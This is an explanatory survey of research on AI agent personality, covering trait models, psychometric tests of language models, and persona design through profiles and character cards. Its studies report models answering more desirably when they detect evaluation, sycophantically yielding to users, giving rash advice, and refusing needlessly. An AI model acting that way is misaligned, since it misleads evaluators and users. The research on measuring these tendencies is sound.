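Some of the Big Five traits are easy to express in an agent's behaviour. Designers of agents have studied extraversion most, probably because it shows in things they can control, such as how much an agent says and how lively it sounds. Designers can also change how a model writes by naming a trait in the prompt.

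Other traits, such as openness to experience and neuroticism, are of little use. It isn't obvious how a bot that handles parcel returns should show more openness, and companies don't want it to be more neurotic. In an earlier study by Dregger, experts considered both traits less relevant to agents. They thought humour and honesty mattered, but the Big Five has no separate trait for either.

The ten factors from Völkel and colleagues have a similar weakness. Several are more useful as a list of faults than as choices, because nobody sets out to build a dysfunctional or confrontational assistant. But even these can help designers. The "dysfunctional" factor, for example, is a reminder that an assistant also conveys a personality when it fails.

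### Models built from machine data

Nikola Kovačević and colleagues (2024) studied the personality that users perceive in GPT-3. According to Dregger and colleagues, Kovačević's team found eight dimensions: decency, profoundness, instability, vibrancy, engagement, neuroticism, serviceability and subservience. In later work the team used five: vibrancy, conscientiousness, civility, artificiality and neuroticism. Two of those five, conscientiousness and neuroticism, have the same names as Big Five traits.

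Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, started from habits that people complain about in language models, such as flattery, needless refusals and unrequested disclaimers. Contreras wrote 300 questions about them and put each one to 25 models 30 times, in a new conversation every time. A comparison with random data suggested 19 factors, but Contreras judged most of them to be by-products of the method and kept five:

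- responsiveness: adapting to the user, structuring answers and engaging with the request
- deference: staying within the request and withholding judgement
- boldness: being original, confident and opinionated
- guardedness: being cautious and refusing ambiguous requests
- verbosity: adding preambles, disclaimers and offers of more help

These factors are closer to what a designer might want to change. The pharmacy's request for caution, for instance, is roughly a request for guardedness. The factors were also reliable, in that two halves of the data gave nearly the same result. But they all come from models' self-descriptions, so Contreras checked them against behaviour.

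The models answered 20 ordinary prompts five times each, producing 2,500 replies, and 151 people rated a sample of 300. The correlation between a model's self-description and people's ratings of its replies averaged only 0.09. Verbosity had the highest correlation, at 0.40, but even this could be chance with so few models. The most striking failure was guardedness, where the correlation was −0.14 even though the human ratings were more reliable than for any other trait. Llama 4 Maverick's self-description placed it slightly below average, while people rated it nearly two standard deviations above average.

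Researchers had already found such a gap with human questionnaires, but they could attribute it to the use of human traits. Contreras's result rules out that explanation. The five traits may still be suitable for describing behaviour, since people can rate a model's replies for guardedness without asking the model anything. The factors themselves are less certain, because several of the 25 models came from the same developers and verbosity looked quite different without OpenAI's models. When Contreras described situations and asked the models to choose a response, their ranking was unrelated to the one from the direct questions.

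### The Artificial Personality Model

Dregger and colleagues combine human and machine traits. Their Artificial Personality Model began with seven traits: extraversion, agreeableness and conscientiousness from the Big Five, humour and honesty from research on human traits beyond the Big Five, and artificiality and serviceability from Völkel and colleagues. They wrote a questionnaire for users, with statements about what the system does, such as "The system hardly varies its tone". After four experts reviewed it, 90 statements remained.

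Three experiments with 395 people in total tested the model. Each experiment changed one trait and included a control version, in which an OpenAI model wrote the replies without personality instructions.

In the first study, 172 people asked a chatbot for film recommendations. The chatbot was either serious or used aggressive humour, friendly humour or jokes at its own expense. In the second, 88 people watched a video of a chatbot handling a parcel return with high, medium or low service orientation, which the researchers now called serviceability. In the third, 135 people consulted a chatbot about three possible phishing emails. The most artificial version had an example greeting that translates as "Human detected", followed by a notice that it was calculating its answer. The least artificial version had a casual greeting with a smiley.

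The second experiment had fewer participants than the questionnaire had statements, and it produced no stable factors. The other two experiments gave similar but not identical results.

| Trait | Film recommendations | Phishing emails |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | found | found |
| Humour | found | found |
| Service orientation | found | found |
| Artificiality | found, in reduced form | found, in reduced form |
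| Machiavellianism (manipulating and controlling the user) | found | found |
| Conscientiousness | found | not found |
| Honesty | not found | found |
| Extraversion | not found | not found |

Machiavellianism wasn't in the original model but formed from statements written for honesty and artificiality. The researchers put the five traits that appeared both times into a core model with 41 statements, and kept conscientiousness and honesty in a longer version for research.

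Dregger and colleagues say extraversion is absent because chatbots rarely start conversations and users don't want them to be assertive. But no experiment made one version more extraverted than another, so the versions may have differed too little in extraversion for a factor to form. In the 1990s, Nass and colleagues' participants easily recognised a computer designed to be dominant.

In the third experiment, participants also rated the chatbot with a 30-item human Big Five questionnaire, which performed badly. Cronbach's alpha measures how consistent the answers within a scale are, and .70 is a common minimum. The Big Five scales scored between .25 for extraversion and .53 for openness, while the new questionnaire's scales scored between .74 and .93. The Big Five items also didn't form interpretable factors, and participants marked them as unsuitable more often, an average of 31 times per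 item compared with about 20 for the new items.

However, the comparison is biased towards the new questionnaire. Dregger and colleagues calculated its scores after sorting its statements by the factors they had just found in the same data and dropping some that didn't fit, but they scored the Big Five scales as originally designed. Some of the difference would probably disappear in a new sample, though scores as low as .25 are hard to explain this way.

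### What changing the traits did to users' experience

Aggressive humour made the film chatbot less satisfying. The aggressive version's average satisfaction score was 2.77, compared with 3.51 for the friendly humour version, 3.69 for the serious version and 3.68 for the control. Social presence, the feeling of being with someone, was also lower with aggressive humour (2.50) than with friendly humour (3.17). Enjoyment didn't differ reliably between the versions.

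Dregger and colleagues suggest that friendly humour tends to increase both satisfaction and social presence. Their results don't support the claim about satisfaction, because the friendly version scored slightly below the control and had an advantage only over the aggressive version. The model also put a joke into almost every message, so the experiment provides little evidence about chatbots that joke occasionally.

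Service orientation had a larger effect. Participants' average likelihood of recommending the parcel chatbot was 2.1 out of 10 for the low version, 7.2 for the medium version, 9.3 for the high version and 8.2 for the control. They were also much less willing to use the low version in future. But the study's definition of service orientation includes being informative and helpful, and participants rated the low version as poor at both, so they may have disliked it for doing its job badly, regardless of its personality.

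People rated the most artificial version of the phishing chatbot 4.06 for how machine-like it seemed, and the least artificial version 2.30. Artificiality had no measurable effect on how they rated the experience or whether they trusted the recommendation.

All the participants were German-speaking, most had a university degree, and each used a text chatbot only briefly or watched a video of one. No study has yet confirmed the core model's traits in an independent sample. The model is a reasonable first description of what users notice about task-oriented chatbots, but it may not fit a companion app, where people talk to the same character for months.

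### New traits or new names

Dregger and colleagues object that researchers who start from machine data may just be renaming human traits. Their main example is Völkel and colleagues' model, which splits agreeableness and so makes earlier findings about agreeable people and agents harder to use. Kovačević and colleagues' move from eight dimensions to five also fits this suspicion.

Contreras compared the new factors with the models' scores on the Big Five Inventory and found no correlation that was statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. However, the largest correlation was 0.53, and 25 models are too few to rule out a correlation that large. The Big Five scores are also a poor standard if, as *Personality Without Persons?* found, they don't measure five separate things in language models.

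The opposite mistake is to assume that a familiar trait name means the same thing for a machine as for a person. In a person, instability means anxiety and mood swings, but an assistant can seem unstable because its software is full of bugs. Dregger and colleagues' agreeableness scale includes the statement "The system believes everything the user says". This might describe a trusting person, but such trust would be a fault in a chatbot that checks for phishing.

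A better test would have people rate many different agents on both human and machine traits. If the machine traits predicted something that the human traits did not, such as which agents people keep using, they would be worth having as separate traits.

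## Whether a model's personality scores predict its behaviour

Studies disagree about whether a model's personality scores predict its behaviour. Pharmacy staff, for example, would like to know whether a chatbot that scores high on conscientiousness in a questionnaire will check a customer's allergies before suggesting a painkiller. Contreras found almost no relation between models' descriptions of themselves and people's ratings of their replies, but other researchers have reported a strong one. Much of the disagreement comes from what each team varied and what it counted as behaviour.

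### Reliability and validity

A test is reliable if it gives consistent results. If Margaret's answers make her look careful on one question and careless on the next, or change completely when staff repeat the test, her score is mostly noise. The formula for Cronbach's alpha, the consistency measure mentioned earlier, is:

alpha = k ÷ (k − 1) × (1 − sum of the questions' variances ÷ variance of the total score)

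Here k is the number of questions. If three questions each have answers with a variance of 1 and the answers are unrelated, the total score has a variance of 3 and alpha is 0. If the answers always rise and fall together, the total has a variance of 9 and alpha is 1.5 × (1 − 3 ÷ 9) = 1.

A test has construct validity if it measures the trait it is supposed to measure. Someone might agree with every statement about being kind on a test only because they agree with nearly any statement. Their agreeableness score would be consistent, but it would reflect a habit of saying yes. To rule this out, researchers check that two tests of the same trait give similar results (convergent validity) and that tests of different traits don't (discriminant validity). They also check that scores relate to other measures in the way theory predicts (criterion validity).

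A test has predictive validity if its scores predict later behaviour. If versions of Margaret that score higher on conscientiousness also check the allergy record more often, the questionnaire has predictive validity for that behaviour. The pharmacy needs a test with predictive validity, which even a reliable test can lack.

### From a statement to a score

The usual procedure is easy to follow with one statement from the Big Five Inventory, "I see myself as someone who is talkative":

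1. The researcher writes a prompt, often with a short description for the model to match, such as a person who keeps a saltwater aquarium and is allergic to peanuts.
2. The prompt then gives the statement and five options, from A for "strongly disagree" to E for "strongly agree".
3. The model computes a probability for each option as the next token. If D is the most likely, the researcher records a 4. Other researchers let the model write its answer and tell it to reply with a single number.
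4. The researcher averages the scores for all the extraversion statements, after reversing those for opposites such as "reserved".
5. The researcher repeats the whole test with different wordings or settings.

Models may have seen the published questionnaires during training, and an earlier answer can influence a later one. Bhandari, Naseem and colleagues (2025) tried to address both problems in *Evaluating Personality Traits in Large Language Models*. They had GPT-4o reword each statement, used a second program to check that the meaning had stayed similar, and shuffled the statements. They then ran each test 100 times and averaged the scores.

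Llama 3.1's personality scores depended on the questionnaire used. It averaged 3.4 for neuroticism on the Big Five Inventory and 1.6 on a 20-question alternative, although both use a five-point scale. A designer who used only one of them would think the model either slightly anxious or very calm, depending on which they chose. Repeating the tests can't resolve this, because each questionnaire may give a stable score that disagrees with the other's.

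Models may also answer differently because they are taking a test. *The Personality Trap* (2026) cites work by Aadesh Salecha and colleagues, who found that several model families gave more socially desirable answers to Big Five questions once they could infer that someone was evaluating them.

### The case for personality tests

*Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023) is the most thorough defence of these tests. An extended version, covering 18 models from the PaLM, Llama 2, Mistral, Mixtral and GPT families, appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025 as *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*.

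The researchers gave each model a 300-question Big Five test, the shorter Big Five Inventory and 11 questionnaires on related subjects such as aggression and creativity. They put each statement in a separate prompt so that no answer could affect another. They made 1,250 versions of each test by combining 50 short biographies with five introductions and five ways of presenting the options. This let them analyse the responses roughly as a psychologist would analyse responses from 1,250 people.

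Models with only pretraining gave inconsistent personality scores. Cronbach's alpha ranged from −0.55 to 0.67 for the pretrained PaLM model with 62 billion parameters, while its post-trained counterpart averaged in the mid to high 0.90s. Scores on the two Big Five tests hardly correlated in the pretrained Llama 2 models, but they correlated at about 0.8 in the larger post-trained versions. The correlation was 0.90 for GPT-4o and for the largest post-trained PaLM model.

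Discriminant validity was harder to achieve. Serapio-García and colleagues wanted a trait's correlation with itself across the two tests to exceed its correlations with other traits by at least 0.40 on average. The average difference was 0.48 for GPT-4o but only 0.28 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The larger post-trained models mostly showed the links that psychologists find in people. For example, versions that scored high on agreeableness scored low on aggression.

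These comparisons are all between questionnaires, so the researchers added a writing task. They prompted the most capable model from each of four families to play 2,250 characters, described with adjectives such as "talkative" and qualifiers up to "extremely", and to write social media posts as each one. A text-analysis tool then rated the personality expressed in the posts. The ratings correlated with the characters' questionnaire scores at 0.67 on average, compared with 0.38 in earlier research on people.

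The correlation is strong, but the same prompt produced both the questionnaire answers and the posts. A model prompted to be extremely anxious will give anxious answers and write anxious posts. The correlation shows that the instruction had similar effects on both tasks, which is useful to know about a persona but provides little evidence about an assistant with no such instruction.

Serapio-García's team compared many characters played by one model, while Zierahn and colleagues compared 244 models with each other. This difference in design explains how the tests can look valid in the first study even though the five-trait structure did not hold in the second. Differences between the characters one model can play don't show how that model differs from other models.

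Social media posts are also close to self-description, because a character can write that it is stressed without having to decide anything under stress. In Cambridge Judge Business School's *Personality test shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits* (2025), Serapio-García warns more broadly that a chatbot can answer a questionnaire as if it were very agreeable and then behave aggressively in real tasks.

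### Comparing self-reports with choices

*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) tested models on choices instead of writing. Twelve post-trained models completed the Big Five Inventory and a questionnaire about self-regulation, which covers self-control and the pursuit of goals. They then did tasks adapted from psychology experiments, which produced five measures of behaviour.

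| Behaviour | What the model does | What the researchers measure |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-taking | Chooses how many of 32 face-down cards to turn over. Good cards earn points, and a bad card loses points and ends the game. | Number of cards |
| Stereotyping | Assigns words such as "peace" and "hostile" to one of two social groups | How unevenly it divides pleasant and unpleasant words |
| Overconfidence | Answers a factual question and rates its confidence from 0 to 10 | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
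| Inconsistency | Sees its own answer and rates its confidence again | Change in the rating |
| Sycophancy | Answers yes or no to a moral dilemma, then sees it again with a user who favours the opposite answer | How often it switches |

The team first used research on people to predict the direction of each link between a model's trait scores and its behaviour. For instance, more self-regulation should go with fewer cards, and more agreeableness with more sycophancy. They then ran each model under 27 combinations of system prompt, randomness setting and repetition, and looked for these links.

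About 24% of the links between personality scores and behaviour were statistically significant, and 52% of those ran in the same direction as in people, compared with 50% expected by chance. A conventional significance test produces about 5% false positives, so the scores were probably not wholly unrelated to behaviour. But a designer who used research about people to interpret them would have been wrong about half the time. The largest models did somewhat better. Of all their links, significant or not, 64% ran in the expected direction for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68% for GPT-4o and 82% for Qwen3 235B, though only Qwen's figure was clearly above chance.

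A weakness of this test is that its three system prompts gave models little reason to change personality. One was blank, one told the model to be a helpful assistant, and one told it to respond to instructions. If a model's agreeableness barely varies, it is hard to tell whether its behaviour varies with it.

Han and colleagues' second experiment avoids this problem by changing the personality on purpose. They told the models to be agreeable, using words such as "supportive" and "compassionate", and compared them with models that had ordinary prompts. They then calculated how well each measure predicted which prompt a model had received. For self-reported agreeableness, the regression coefficient (β) was 3.95, which means that a rise of one standard deviation in the score multiplied the odds that the model had the agreeable persona by about 52. For sycophancy, β was 0.03, which multiplies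 the odds by 1.03 and could easily be chance.

Prompt style made little difference to the self-reports, where β stayed between about 3.6 and 4.4. For sycophancy, β ranged from −0.05 to 0.32 and was statistically significant with at least one style, so the persona may have affected behaviour slightly. A second persona, with words such as "disciplined" and "goal-oriented", raised self-reported self-regulation but had no reliable effect on the card game. It raised self-reported conscientiousness even more, and lowered self-reported openness.

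The tasks may not be fair tests of these personas, though. A compassionate character needn't change its mind about a moral dilemma because a user disagrees, and a goal-oriented character that has to maximise its points might calculate the best number of cards. The models could answer only with a word or a number, so they couldn't show a warmer tone. The experiment shows that a persona can transform a model's self-description while barely changing its choices in particular tasks, but the persona may still affect other behaviour.

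This fits Brennan and Cheong's distinction between style and stance. The earlier study's posts mostly measured how a character sounds, while the tasks here measured what a model decides.

### Asking about intentions instead of traits

Even in people, broad traits only weakly predict specific acts, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20. For example, someone can be generally cautious and still drive fast. Several of the same researchers therefore wondered whether they had asked the models the wrong questions. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, June 2026) compared the Big Five with questions based on the Theory of Planned Behavior.

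The psychologist Icek Ajzen developed the theory of planned behaviour to explain specific actions. It holds that people's intentions predict their actions, and that those intentions depend on their attitude to the action, the social pressure they feel and how much control they think they have. A Big Five statement might describe being cautious in general, whereas a statement for this theory would describe turning over cards carefully in a particular game. In people, such intentions correlate with behaviour at about 0.47.

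The researchers tested 11 models on risk-taking, sycophancy, honesty about confidence, and stereotyping. For each task, they wrote questions about two policies. For sycophancy, these were relying on independent judgement and deferring when uncertain. Each model answered questions about one policy and then did the task in the same conversation, with no instruction to be consistent. The researchers measured how closely its behaviour matched that policy.

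Across the three tasks other than stereotyping, self-reports and behaviour correlated at 0.40 on average, which is within the usual human range. On the same tasks, the best Big Five traits correlated with behaviour at only 0.06 or 0.07, and none of these figures was distinguishable from zero.

A correlation of 0.40 accounts for only 16% of the variation in behaviour, so the intention questions were far from precise predictors. Including stereotyping lowers the average correlation to 0.25. The researchers had expected a different result for stereotyping because the theory covers deliberate actions, but a designer would want to know about stereotyping too.

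The Big Five's failure to predict behaviour doesn't seem to come from inconsistent answers. When the models played different personas, alpha for the five traits averaged between 0.79 and 0.86, about the same as for people. Alpha was lower without personas, partly because GPT-4o mini's answers hardly varied, and the researchers used no personas when they compared the two sets of questions. But the intention questions and the questions accompanying them were no more consistent, averaging 0.52 to 0.71, and they still predicted behaviour better.

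### Why some links disappear in a new conversation

A model might act on its stated intentions within a conversation simply because its answers are part of the text it processes when it does the task. To test whether this explained the results, Kocielnik and colleagues repeated the experiment with the questions and the task in separate conversations. The last column of the table shows how closely behaviour in the two kinds of conversation matched.

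| Task | Link in the same conversation | Link in separate conversations | Consistency of behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Stereotyping | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

The link for sycophancy disappeared. The models' descriptions of themselves stayed fairly similar between the two set-ups, with a correlation of 0.59, but their behaviour changed. Models almost never gave way to the user after answering questions about independent judgement. In a fresh conversation, Qwen3 235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 gave way most of the time. The questionnaire had worked like an instruction, so it had partly created the behaviour it seemed to predict.

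Most of the link for honesty remained. The researchers explain this by proposing that training shapes both how a model describes its confidence and how it rates it, so neither has to be in the conversation to affect the other. They treat this as provisional because the two honesty policies, keeping confidence accurate and keeping it stable, aren't opposites. The link for risk-taking was weak in both set-ups.

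Stereotyping hardly changed between conversations, which suggests that it comes from training. The negative correlation is harder to interpret. Kocielnik's team reads it as a sign that models with stronger intentions to avoid bias produced more of it, as sometimes happens when people try to suppress a prejudice. It may instead result from how the score was defined. The score measured how well behaviour matched the policy in the questions, so a model that favours the unbiased policy but stereotypes regardless would get a negative correlation without becoming any more biased. Under both explanations, a model's stated intention to avoid bias is poor evidence that it will do so.

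Averages also hide large differences between models. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clear positive link between personality scores and behaviour across separate conversations. Qwen3 235B, the best performer in *The Personality Illusion*, fell from 0.72 to −0.14.

A persona can make a chatbot describe itself more consistently without making the description more accurate. When the researchers repeated the test with 30 personas, the models' self-reports became more consistent between conversations in 75% of the combinations of model and task. But the link between self-reports and behaviour did not return in any model that had lost it, and for honesty it weakened from 0.53 to 0.38.

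### Self-reports and advice

Card games and yes-or-no dilemmas are a long way from most chatbots' work. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, first posted in February 2026) tested 25 models on giving advice, which is closer to that work.

The researchers took statements from questionnaires on empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness, and rewrote them as statements about advice. A statement about planning ahead, for instance, would become "I recommend that a person should be future oriented." For each statement, they had a model write scenarios in which a user must choose between an action that fits the statement and one that opposes it, such as saving for retirement or spending a year travelling. Three people checked every scenario, and ten others chose the action they preferred. This left 2,262 scenarios.

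The models rated their agreement with the statements and, separately, advised the users. Another model classified the advice by the action it recommended. Taubenfeld and colleagues compared the ratings with the advice only in scenarios where less than 70% of people agreed on an action, because when one option is plainly sensible, a model's choice reveals little about its personality.

All 25 models rated themselves below the midpoint for impulsiveness, yet most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. Self-reports also often failed to predict how the models' behaviour would rank on a trait. Individual models sometimes acted less on the statements they agreed with more strongly.

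The mismatch on impulsiveness is weaker evidence than it seems, because the midpoint of a rating scale isn't equivalent to half of a set of scenarios, and different scenarios could have produced a different percentage. The failure to rank the models is better evidence, because every model faced the same scenarios. However, when the researchers took one answer from each of ten models, at least 83% agreed on average, even where people were evenly divided. Models that differ so little would be hard to rank with any questionnaire.

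The models also had to recommend one action in at most two sentences. Without this rule they often hedged, so the results apply to users who insist on a clear answer. A model that normally presents both sides might look more impulsive when forced to choose. Still, users do insist, and some of the advice was poor. For example, when a user had five minutes to buy a trip to Iceland but hadn't checked their savings or work schedule, Grok 4 recommended booking it. Every person who rated the scenario preferred to wait.

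This study has an advantage over the experiments with card games, because its statements and scenarios are both about giving advice. The self-reports still predicted the advice poorly, so broad questions can't be the whole problem.

### Checking a persona by questionnaire

The pharmacy can use a questionnaire to check quickly that the system prompt has had some effect. If staff write that Margaret is patient but her answers describe someone irritable, the prompt probably needs work. The writing experiment also suggests that a large shift in her scores will show up in how she sounds, at least when the prompt describes the trait strongly.

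Good scores don't show that Margaret will act in character. In the persona experiments, which are the closest match to the pharmacy's situation, the prompt changed models' self-reports far more reliably than their choices. Margaret could describe herself as extremely careful and still give in when a customer insists that ibuprofen has never caused them trouble.

It is less clear whether questionnaires can help the pharmacy choose between models. Kocielnik's team thinks they can, because in its data differences between models' self-reports were associated with differences in their behaviour. The rankings from Contreras and from Taubenfeld's team suggest they can't, and those studies covered more than twice as many models. Picking a model on its scores alone would be a mistake.

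Having a second language model rate the replies can give false reassurance, because its ratings may agree with the first model's self-report while both differ from what customers notice. On responsiveness, Contreras found that models' self-reports correlated at 0.53 with ratings by other models but at only 0.18 with ratings by people.

A better test directly measures the behaviour that matters. Staff could ask Margaret about ibuprofen in 100 new conversations, using the real system prompt and a customer record that lists an aspirin allergy, and count how often she gives the warning. In some conversations the customer should push back or claim that a doctor has already approved it. Staff should not ask her about caution beforehand, since that could make her more careful than she would be with a real customer.

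If she gives the warning all 100 times, the pharmacy can be about 95% confident that she would omit it in fewer than 3% of similar conversations. That may still be too often for a drug allergy, and staff would then need more test conversations or a separate safeguard. They should also repeat the test whenever the developer updates the model, because a new version may behave differently under the same prompt.

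## Persona and profile as text given to the agent

The pharmacy can create Margaret by describing her in a few sentences, because current language models follow written instructions. The neural chatbots of ten years ago did not, and their developers first represented a character as a list of numbers, then as a form with labelled fields, and only later as ordinary text.

### A vector for each speaker

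Early neural chatbots learned from conversations between many people, and their answers tended not to fit a single person. Li and colleagues trained one on 25 million snippets of Twitter conversation. It said it lived in Los Angeles, then answered Madrid when they asked for the city and England when they asked for the country. Each answer was a likely reply to its question, but the three contradicted each other.

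Li's team then gave each of 74,003 Twitter users a vector, a list of numbers that stands for that person. The network wrote a reply one word at a time and computed its internal state at each step from three inputs:

new state = f(previous state, previous word, speaker vector)

The vector therefore affected the probability of every word. Training adjusted its numbers, along with the network's weights, whenever the network predicted that person's next word badly. People who wrote alike ended up with similar vectors, so if one British-sounding user had written that they lived in the UK, the model became more likely to give the same answer for another British-sounding user who had never said where they lived.

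Speaker vectors improved consistency modestly. Judges compared versions with and without the vectors on pairs of answers that should agree, such as a country and a city. Excluding ties, they found the version with vectors more consistent in 56.7% of cases. One simulated user still named business as their major but said they had studied psychology at college.

People also talk differently to different listeners, so the researchers tried combining the speaker's vector with the listener's. They trained this version on scripts from two television comedies, and it did about as well as the speaker vector alone. They suspected that the scripts' 69,565 lines were too few to learn from.

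Nobody can read a speaker vector or write one from scratch. To create Margaret this way, the pharmacy would need a large collection of things she had already said, and it couldn't correct her age without retraining.

### Labelled facts

A new chatbot has no past conversations to learn from, as Qian, Huang and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Assigning Personality/Identity to a Chatting Machine for Coherent Conversation Generation*. They gave theirs a profile made of attributes and values: its name was Wang Zai, its age 3, its gender boy, its hobby cartoons and its speciality the piano. The system used the profile in three steps:

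1. A classifier estimated whether the reply needed the profile. "How old are you?" does, but "How old is your father?" doesn't.
2. If so, the system picked the most relevant attribute.
3. The network started from the value, such as "piano", wrote backwards to the beginning of the sentence and then forwards to the end.

This guarantees that the value appears in the reply, whereas a speaker vector only makes some words more likely. *Personalized Dialogue Generation with Diversified Traits* (2019) used attributes such as age, gender, location and interests for 8.47 million speakers. One of its methods used these attributes to adjust next-word probabilities directly.

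Anyone can read a form like this and correct it. But it covers only the questions its designer foresaw, and it is poor at expressing manner, because an entry like "Manner: patient" has to affect how the agent phrases everything, while "Speciality: piano" can go straight into a sentence.

### A restaurant bot that adapts to the user

The same format can describe the user. Joshi, Mi and Faltings (2017), in *Personalization in Goal-oriented Dialog*, built a set of artificial conversations in which a bot books a restaurant. Each conversation starts with the user's gender, age group, diet and favourite dish.

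The user's diet and favourite dish affect which restaurants the bot suggests first. Each restaurant has a rating from 1 to 8, and gets 8 more points if it suits the diet and 2.5 more if it specialises in the dish. Four invented restaurants would score as follows for a vegetarian who loves pizza.

| Restaurant | Rating | Diet | Dish | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetarian, specialises in pizza | 3 | 8 | 2.5 | 13.5 |
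| Vegetarian, specialises in pasta | 5 | 8 | 0 | 13 |
| Not vegetarian, specialises in pizza | 8 | 0 | 2.5 | 10.5 |
| Vegetarian, specialises in risotto | 2 | 8 | 0 | 10 |

Joshi and colleagues wrote that a vegetarian would always see the vegetarian restaurants first. The last two rows show that their formula allows exceptions.

The user's age and gender change the bot's tone. It greets a young man with "hey dude what is up" and an elderly woman with "good day madam how could i assist you today". Age also affects content. A young user who asks for contact details gets a social media link, while everyone else gets a phone number.

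The neural networks of the time learned the tone easily. The standard network chose the right reply 99.8% of the time in a task that required tracking the request and using the right style. Its accuracy fell to 58.9% when it also had to rank restaurants. Storing the profile separately from the conversation raised this to 68.6%. A program with handwritten rules scored 100% on every task, because the researchers had generated the conversations from rules. These results show that using a profile to reason is harder than using it to choose a tone, but the dataset contains no evidence about what real users want.

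### Persona-Chat

In 2018 Zhang and colleagues replaced the form with sentences. They created their dataset, Persona-Chat, with paid online workers in three stages.

First, workers wrote 1,155 personas of at least five short sentences each. The only example they saw described a vegetarian who likes swimming and the band Maroon 5, has a new job in advertising design, and has a father who used to work for Ford. Other workers then rewrote every persona without reusing its main words, so that "I like basketball" might become "I am a big fan of Michael Jordan". Finally, the researchers paired workers at random, gave each one a persona to play and asked them to get to know each other. In an early trial people had talked too much about themselves, so the instructions also told workers to ask questions. This produced 10,907 conversations containing 162,064 messages.

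Some of the models that Zhang's team trained on this data simply received the persona's sentences joined to the conversation. Another model compared the conversation with each sentence and gave the closest ones more weight:

weight of sentence i = e^(similarity of i) ÷ sum of e^(similarity) over all the sentences

Suppose the other person asks about pets, and "I recently got a cat" has a similarity of 1 while the other four sentences have 0. The cat sentence then gets a weight of about 0.40 and the others about 0.15 each. The model adds the weighted sentences to its representation of the conversation and uses the total to choose a reply.

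This model picked the real next message from 20 candidates 31.8% of the time without a persona and 50.9% of the time with one. With the reworded personas, its accuracy was only 35.4%, so matching words accounted for much of the gain.

After chatting with the best model, people could tell its profile from a random one 81% of the time, compared with 59% for a similar model without a persona. But they rated the model with a persona less engaging, at 3.50 out of 5 compared with 3.88. Its consistency score was slightly higher, at 3.44 compared with 3.36, but that difference is too small to mean much with 100 conversations per model.

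Sutcliffe considers a text persona the dominant way to specify a chatbot's personality and explains that it is richer than a set of Big Five scores, works with many kinds of model, and is short enough to be practical. Other researchers added personas and conversations for a competition, and a Japanese team repeated the procedure with 100 personas and 5,000 conversations.

Most of these "personas" are really profiles. Zhang's team wanted topics people could bring up in conversation, and workers supplied pets, relatives, jobs and favourite foods. Sutcliffe also objects that a random combination of facts isn't a personality.

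### Example dialogues and character cards

Developers can also give the agent examples of a character's dialogue. Sutcliffe calls this an implicit scheme because the examples convey the personality without stating it. Researchers have trained models on television scripts, and a Microsoft dataset covers 100 situations in five styles, including professional, witty and caring. With a current language model, a developer can put a few sample exchanges in the prompt for the model to imitate.

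Examples convey manner well, since dry humour is easier to demonstrate than to describe, but they don't show which of their features matter. If Margaret mentions tea in both of her sample conversations, the model may bring up tea with every customer. The samples also give the model no facts about her beyond those they contain.

Users of companion apps and role-playing software such as SillyTavern often write a character card, a short text that describes the character. Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CompanionSafe*, used cards with three fields to test companions for harmful behaviour:

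- name
- description: who the character is and how they are related to the user
- personality: their temperament and way of speaking

Margaret's card might describe her as a patient, cautious retired nurse who helps the pharmacy's customers and never uses jargon. The card goes into the system prompt as ordinary text, so it can affect every word of the reply without any special component.

Removing persona text can greatly change an agent's responses. In *Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship* (2026), models simulated different professional groups screening clinical trials. On a scale from 0 to 1, the association between a group's profession and its priorities was 0.93 with persona descriptions and 0.06 without them, although the researchers didn't keep the rest of the prompt identical in every comparison.

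A card can describe almost anything that fits in words, including a relationship, which a list of attributes represents poorly. But the agent may not act on the description, and, as Sun and colleagues warned, it leaves most of the persona's life unspecified.

### Contradictions

Sun and colleagues distinguish consistency from coherence. A character is inconsistent if it is a child in one message and talks like an old person in another. It is incoherent if its attributes don't fit together, for example if it mentions taking a trip with its wife for its fifth birthday.

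*Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) measures consistency in three ways. In each, a second language model acts as a judge, scoring 1 for agreement and 0 for contradiction.

- Prompt-to-line consistency is the share of the character's messages that agree with its description. Margaret would lose points for writing that she had never worked in a hospital.
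- Line-to-line consistency is the share of messages that agree with every earlier message. If Margaret mentions two sons and later has no children, the later message gets a 0, even though her description doesn't mention children.
- Question-and-answer consistency compares answers based on the description with answers based on the conversation so far. If a patient's description includes social anxiety but the patient looks forward to big parties, the answers will differ.

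The line-to-line measure is strict because a single conflict with any earlier message results in a score of 0. None of the three measures scores how interesting a character is, so an agent that never reveals anything about itself could score very well.

Abdulhai's team then used the scores as rewards in reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights to make high-scoring replies more likely. They trained models to play a student, a patient in therapy and a conversation partner, and cut inconsistency by more than 55%. The measures had agreed with human judgements in earlier checks, but a judge model provided both the rewards and the final scores, so part of the gain may reflect that model's biases rather than better consistency. A pharmacy that rents access to a model and can't change its weights also can't use this method.

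### Forgetting over long conversations

An agent can also lose its character gradually without contradicting any particular fact. Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, had seven models play eight fictional characters, including HAL 9000 and Michael Scott from *The Office*, for more than 100 rounds. They cut each conversation off at ten points and asked the same test questions at each point.

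The characters' knowledge, style and consistency all declined, and their Big Five scores moved towards those of the same model with no persona. The decline was worse when users asked for recipes and travel plans than when they interviewed the character about itself. The decline occurred even though the longest conversation for each model was well within the amount of text it could process.

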